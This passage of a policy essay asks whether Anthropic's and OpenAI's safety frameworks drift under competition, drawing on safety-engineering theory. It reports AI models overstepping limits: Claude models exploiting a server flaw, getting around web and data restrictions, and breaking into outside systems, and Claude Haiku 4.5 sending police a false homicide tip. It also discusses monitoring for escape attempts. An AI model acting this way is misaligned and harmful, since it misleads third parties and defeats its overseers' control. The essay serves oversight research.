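Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests, much as Alaska Airlines did with jackscrew maintenance. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late. It said the delay had improved them, and that it was extending the interval to avoid rushed work. Rushed tests may be of little use, but a three-day delay is a weak reason to extend the interval by three months.

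The May 2025 change was a single footnote, which Anthropic called minor. It narrowed a requirement in the same month that Anthropic first put that level of safeguards into effect and so had to start meeting the requirement.

The change of February 2026 was easy to see. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

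Neither promise applies if a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to keep going would be greatest. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Rasmussen described regulators who could not keep up with technology, and Anthropic had the same trouble with its own products.

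Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that no company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". It argued that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

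Competition was part of Anthropic's decision. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, and Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word.

Anthropic notes that it could have kept the old policy and defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. That would have been harder for outsiders to detect than publicly withdrawing the promise, and closer to drift.

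### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy first published in December 2023. A model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. A group of internal safety leaders recommends what to do, but the company's leadership can reject the advice.

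OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

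The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the total. The worse the rival behaves, the easier the condition is to meet. But the promise of a public announcement is useful, because outsiders would know if OpenAI ever relied on the clause.

The 2025 version also moved the risk of AI-driven political persuasion out of the framework, leaving it to other company rules. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both changes. OpenAI made the framework stricter in other ways. It began tracking self-improving AI as a separate danger and added reports on whether its safeguards work.

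The framework was seriously tested in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had Critical ability in cybersecurity. The company slowed work on the model and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It later paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that Astra reached the Critical level, the first of the company's models to do so.

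So a rule written in April 2025 slowed the company 16 months later, when obeying it was expensive. Simple drift does not explain that well. But the timing makes it hard to separate the rule's effect from that of the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the incident and Astra as evidence of growing risk.

OpenAI then announced that it would rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company may learn most about a limit when it reaches it, but it also has the strongest reason to move the limit then. Krasnovsky's software monitor had to record changes to a limit as well as movement toward it, and outsiders will need to track both at OpenAI. They can check whether the new framework still requires a halt at the Critical level.

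OpenAI has also made monitoring compulsory when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20 per cent to the computing required. Rasmussen would expect constant pressure to spend less on monitoring.

Reports about OpenAI's staff are harder to interpret. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

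In November, OpenAI began a trial in which four outside groups assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the trial, which has rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Barkett and colleagues recommend something close to this, but with evaluators who do not need the developer's cooperation.

### How long a false police tip went unnoticed

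A company can enforce a safety policy only if it knows what its models are doing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows how long it can take to find out. The company reported that its Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. It said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

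In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that had a police form for tips. It filled in the form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions." Leveson looks for this kind of flaw, where a constraint leaves out a hazardous action. The instructions also left the model to judge what counted as destructive.

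Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first heard of the tip from Anthropic on Wednesday, 7 October. Anthropic published its report two days later.

The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says they criticised the time it took to report the incident. But detection was the larger problem, since Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police.

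The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. That kept detectives from wasting time on it, but also meant none of them could ask Anthropic about it. Rasmussen warned that barriers can hide the failures they stop.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these." Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute has also stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

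An earlier search had shown a similar weakness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some records, and then found a fourth incident, from January. It widened the search to about 481 million records, flagged 9.2 million for closer review in a first scan, and found nothing else as serious.

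In all four cases, Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The process model behind the tests was wrong, and for months no feedback corrected it. Work for an outside evaluator revealed the gap in the first search, which supports Barkett and colleagues' call for companies to report their findings externally.

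Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a person. If it works, Anthropic should learn of such events almost immediately. But the false tip involved neither an escape nor unexpected access, so detecting another false tip would require a different check.

### Drift, open revision and learning

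People use the word "drift" for several kinds of change that need different remedies. In unnoticed drift, practice becomes less safe without anybody realising. In open revision under competition, a company openly weakens a commitment and cites competition from its rivals as a reason. In learning, a company changes a rule because evidence shows that the rule works badly.

The table gives the most likely reading of the main events.

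| Event | Most likely reading | Theory that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws its unilateral commitment to pause | Open revision, with some learning | Rasmussen, on competition |
| Anthropic doubles the interval between tests | Learning or drift | Dekker, on small steps |
| OpenAI leaves a model unmonitored | Mistaken belief about what the model could do | Leveson, on process models |
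| Anthropic takes 72 days to find the false tip | Missing feedback | Leveson, on feedback |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra | A limit that held, at least at first | Leveson, on enforced constraints |
| Both companies bring in more outside reviewers | Learning | Leveson, on feedback |

The withdrawal of the pause commitment is weaker evidence for Barkett and colleagues' argument than it first appears. They distinguish the normalisation of deviance from cases in which decision makers consciously weigh safety against other benefits. Anthropic made this trade-off consciously and published its reasoning. Rasmussen's theory fits better because it requires only competitive pressure and applies even when people know what they are doing.

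Training staff to recognise drift would therefore not have preserved the commitment. If competition is the reason, the likely remedy is a rule that binds all competitors, which Anthropic says it wants. If drift goes unnoticed, the remedy is better monitoring and regular comparisons with past practice.

An open revision can still make later drift easier. Future employees may treat the February 2026 policy as normal and judge the next change against it rather than the original promise. The greasing interval at Alaska Airlines grew this way, although nobody has shown that the same thing is happening at Anthropic.

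### The case against drift

Vaughan's theory concerns departures from a safety norm, and AI has no mature norm to depart from. In 2023, Anthropic left its higher safety levels largely undefined because it didn't yet know what they should require. Dekker said that the first maintenance rules for a new machine are always provisional. The same is true of the first rules for a new kind of AI, so some early changes to them should count as corrections rather than drift.

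Barkett and colleagues find the lack of a norm more worrying, because whatever the companies do becomes the standard. But counting a missing norm, as well as a broken one, as evidence of deviance makes their theory harder to test, because it is difficult to say what would count against the theory. The companies' published promises are a better baseline, since anyone can compare them with what the companies later do.

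The historical cases also can't show how likely failure is, because Barkett and colleagues chose well-documented disasters. They concede that the cases show how the mechanisms work, "not how often they end in failure."

AI companies also publish many of their failures. Most of the facts about the false tip and the earlier break-ins come from Anthropic, whereas the managers of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* did not warn other captains about ships that had sailed with open doors. Barkett and colleagues accept that AI developers know more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. But openness doesn't rule out normalisation, since NASA's engineers openly documented the damage to the O-rings for years before *Challenger*. It matters more whether a company changes its practice after a report, as Anthropic did when it turned off internet access.

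Published failures are a poor way to compare companies, because the one that searches hardest and reports most will look the worst.

### What data would decide the matter

Researchers can't tell from policy revisions alone whether a developer was learning or responding to competition, because rivals release new models so often. If an important model comes out every month, every revision will follow one within a month, whatever its cause. Researchers would have to check whether revisions follow releases more closely than randomly chosen dates do. They should also ask people who don't know the dates or the companies to judge whether each revision loosens or tightens the policy.

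Thresholds fixed in advance would help more. Before training a model, a company could tell an outside body which test results would require a halt and why it chose them. If the company later raised the threshold, the outside body could see whether it had new evidence about the danger or had raised the threshold only because a model was about to fail.

Companies could also publish how often they waive a safety requirement and how often leaders overrule their safety advisers. OpenAI's framework already distinguishes between a recommendation and the leadership's decision, so the company should be able to count the disagreements. Anthropic's policy requires quarterly reports to its board on possible breaches, and the company could publish the totals.

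The number of decisions matters too. If a company grants 2 waivers in 10 decisions one year and 6 in 60 the next, the count has tripled but the rate has fallen from 20 per cent to 10. The rate can also fall because staff have stopped asking for waivers and started ignoring the rule, so outside reviewers would need to check a random sample of decisions against what people actually did. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe. It could miss the kind of drift that Barkett and colleagues fear most.

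The time between an incident and its discovery is another useful measure. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in and 72 days to find the false tip. These two cases are too few and too different to show a trend, but a company could plant harmless test incidents in its own records and publish how long its monitors took to find them. Delays that grew while the written policy stayed the same would be good evidence of unnoticed drift.

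Anthropic's explanation for dropping its commitment to pause can also be tested. If governments required every leading developer to meet the same safeguards, a pause would no longer hand the lead to less careful rivals. A company that had weakened its promise only because of competition should then be willing to restore it.
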